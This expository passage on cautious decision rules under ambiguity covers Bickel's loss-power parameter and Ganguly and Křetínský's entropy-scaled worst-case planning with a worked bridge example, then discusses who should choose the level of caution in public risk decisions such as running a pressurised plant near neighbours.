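Sometimes the value of κ makes no difference. Bickel returns to Ellsberg's urn of 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones, and supposes that the agent has seen one black ball drawn and put back. With Bickel's choice of priors, the agent should bet on black instead of red, and on "black or yellow" instead of "red or yellow", at every level of caution.

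*Departing from Bayesian inference toward minimaxity* (Bickel, 2017) proposes a simpler parameter, the power to which the agent raises each loss before minimising the average. A power of 1 gives ordinary averaging, and with an infinite power the agent guards only against the largest loss. If the manager measures losses as shortfalls from 100, she runs Fast when the power is below about 1.05, runs Careful when it is between about 1.05 and 3.8, and stops when it is higher.

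With enough data, any finite power gives the same choice as the ordinary Bayesian rule. Once the true state is known, the action with the smallest loss also has the smallest loss raised to a power. But this applies only to uncertainty that data can remove. The manager could open thousands of other valves to learn more precisely how often valves seize, but she wouldn't know whether hers has, so the power would still affect her choice.

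### Caution that relaxes as belief sharpens

Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, make this relaxation explicit. Their agent is unsure which type of environment it is in. It plans against an imaginary opponent who may shift its predictions towards worse results, and the size of the permitted shift is a caution parameter multiplied by the *entropy* of its belief:

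H = −Σ b(z) × ln b(z)

Here b(z) is the probability of type z. Entropy is zero when the agent is certain and about 0.69 when it thinks two types equally likely.

In their example, an agent has to cross a bridge. Sprinting costs 1 and crawling costs 20. Reaching the other side earns 100, and falling loses 1,000. Crawling always succeeds, while sprinting succeeds in benign conditions and ends in a fall in adversarial ones. With the caution parameter at 1, the worst-case values are:

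| Belief that conditions are benign | Entropy | Sprint | Crawl | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | −1,001 | −682 | Crawl |
| 85% | 0.423 | −531 | −385 | Crawl |
| 98.3% | 0.087 | −16 | −16 | Either |
| 99% | 0.056 | 26 | 18 | Sprint |

The agent crawls until it is about 98% confident that conditions are benign, and then it sprints. An agent that only compared average payoffs would switch at exactly the same point. If q is the probability of benign conditions, sprinting earns 1,100q − 1,001 on average and crawling earns 80, so the two are equal when q is 1,081/1,100, or 98.3%. Near the switch, the imaginary opponent lowers both values by 1,100 × H, so the penalties cancel. Ganguly and Křetínský acknowledge that the caution parameter doesn't move the switching point in this example.

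The penalty on crawling is odd because crawling succeeds in both types of environment. If the opponent could affect only sprinting, the agent would wait until it was about 99.8% confident. The method can therefore change behaviour, but only if the designer chooses which predictions the opponent may tamper with, and that choice matters as much as the parameter.

As the agent learns, the opponent adds less to the probability of falling while sprinting but multiplies it by more, so caution relaxes in absolute terms and tightens in relative terms. At 85% confidence, the opponent raises the probability from 15% to about 57%, a factor of 3.8. At 99%, it raises it from 1% to about 6.6%, a factor of 6.6. By a formula that Ganguly and Křetínský prove for cases with one good and one catastrophic result, the opponent's effect is like averaging over the worst 26% of cases at 85% confidence and the worst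 15% at 99%.

Caution can also keep the agent from learning. Crawling leads to the same result in both types of environment, so an agent that crawls gains no evidence about which type it is in and will crawl forever unless it learns from another source. Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the agent's expected reward approaches that of a fully informed agent, but they assume that it keeps meeting situations that distinguish the types. They calculated the bridge values from formulas and have not yet tested the method on a large problem. Misleading evidence can also produce low entropy, which makes the agent less cautious when it is most mistaken.

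Their paper also shows that a limit such as 0.25 means little unless the measure is specified. In another example, the agent assigns zero probability to a catastrophe and expects a reward of 57.5. With a limit of 0.25 on one common measure, the opponent can only reweight results that the agent already considers possible, and the worst case is −3.4. With the same limit on the measure that Ganguly and Křetínský use, the opponent can move probability onto the catastrophe, and the worst case is −345.

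### When those at risk do not choose

In many public decisions, experts supply the facts and elected officials supply the values. Hill credits the expected-reward rule with keeping these roles separate, since probabilities express beliefs and rewards express values. A prudence parameter can mix the two roles. An inspector who reports only that a valve has "no serious fault" may have ignored a 1% chance that it has seized, thereby deciding for everyone else how much risk is acceptable. It would be better to report the probabilities, or Hill's ranges with the confidence in each, and let someone with the authority to accept the risk choose the level of caution. Bickel similarly suggests that the needs of an organisation or a collaborating scientist, rather than the statistician's own attitude, may determine the degree of caution.

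This doesn't settle whose needs should count. Suppose the company bears 500 of the 3,000 points lost when a vessel bursts at full pressure and the neighbours bear 2,500, while the company bears 150 of the 200 points lost when it runs Careful with a seized valve and the neighbours bear 50. The company receives all the other rewards. If it averages only its own rewards, it will run Fast until the chance of a seized valve reaches about 9%, instead of the 1.25% that applies when everyone's losses count. For the neighbours, Stop dominates both other actions, because they gain nothing from production.

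This disagreement is about who gains and who loses, so no prudence parameter will resolve it. If the law makes the company compensate the neighbours in full, the company's switching point returns to 1.25%. But a company that would go bankrupt after an explosion can't pay in full, and money can't compensate people who have died. This is a good reason to give the neighbours, or a regulator acting for them, a say in setting the parameter.

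The people harmed by caution may also have no say in the decision. If the plant makes chlorine for drinking water, a regulator who considers only the neighbours will stop production and may expose a whole city to disease. Patients waiting for a drug are in a similar position when an agency demands more evidence of its safety. A fair procedure has to hear from both the people exposed to the hazard and the people harmed by caution. Showing them the drawbacks of each setting, as the table of missed cases and regret does, gives them something concrete to argue about.

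Whoever chooses the cut-off should choose it before seeing the probabilities for the case at hand. A manager who already knows that the posterior probabilities are 90%, 9% and 1% can decide to run Fast and then announce a cut-off of 0.10, or decide to stop and announce 0.01. Anyone who didn't know when she picked the cut-off could mistake either number for a considered policy.
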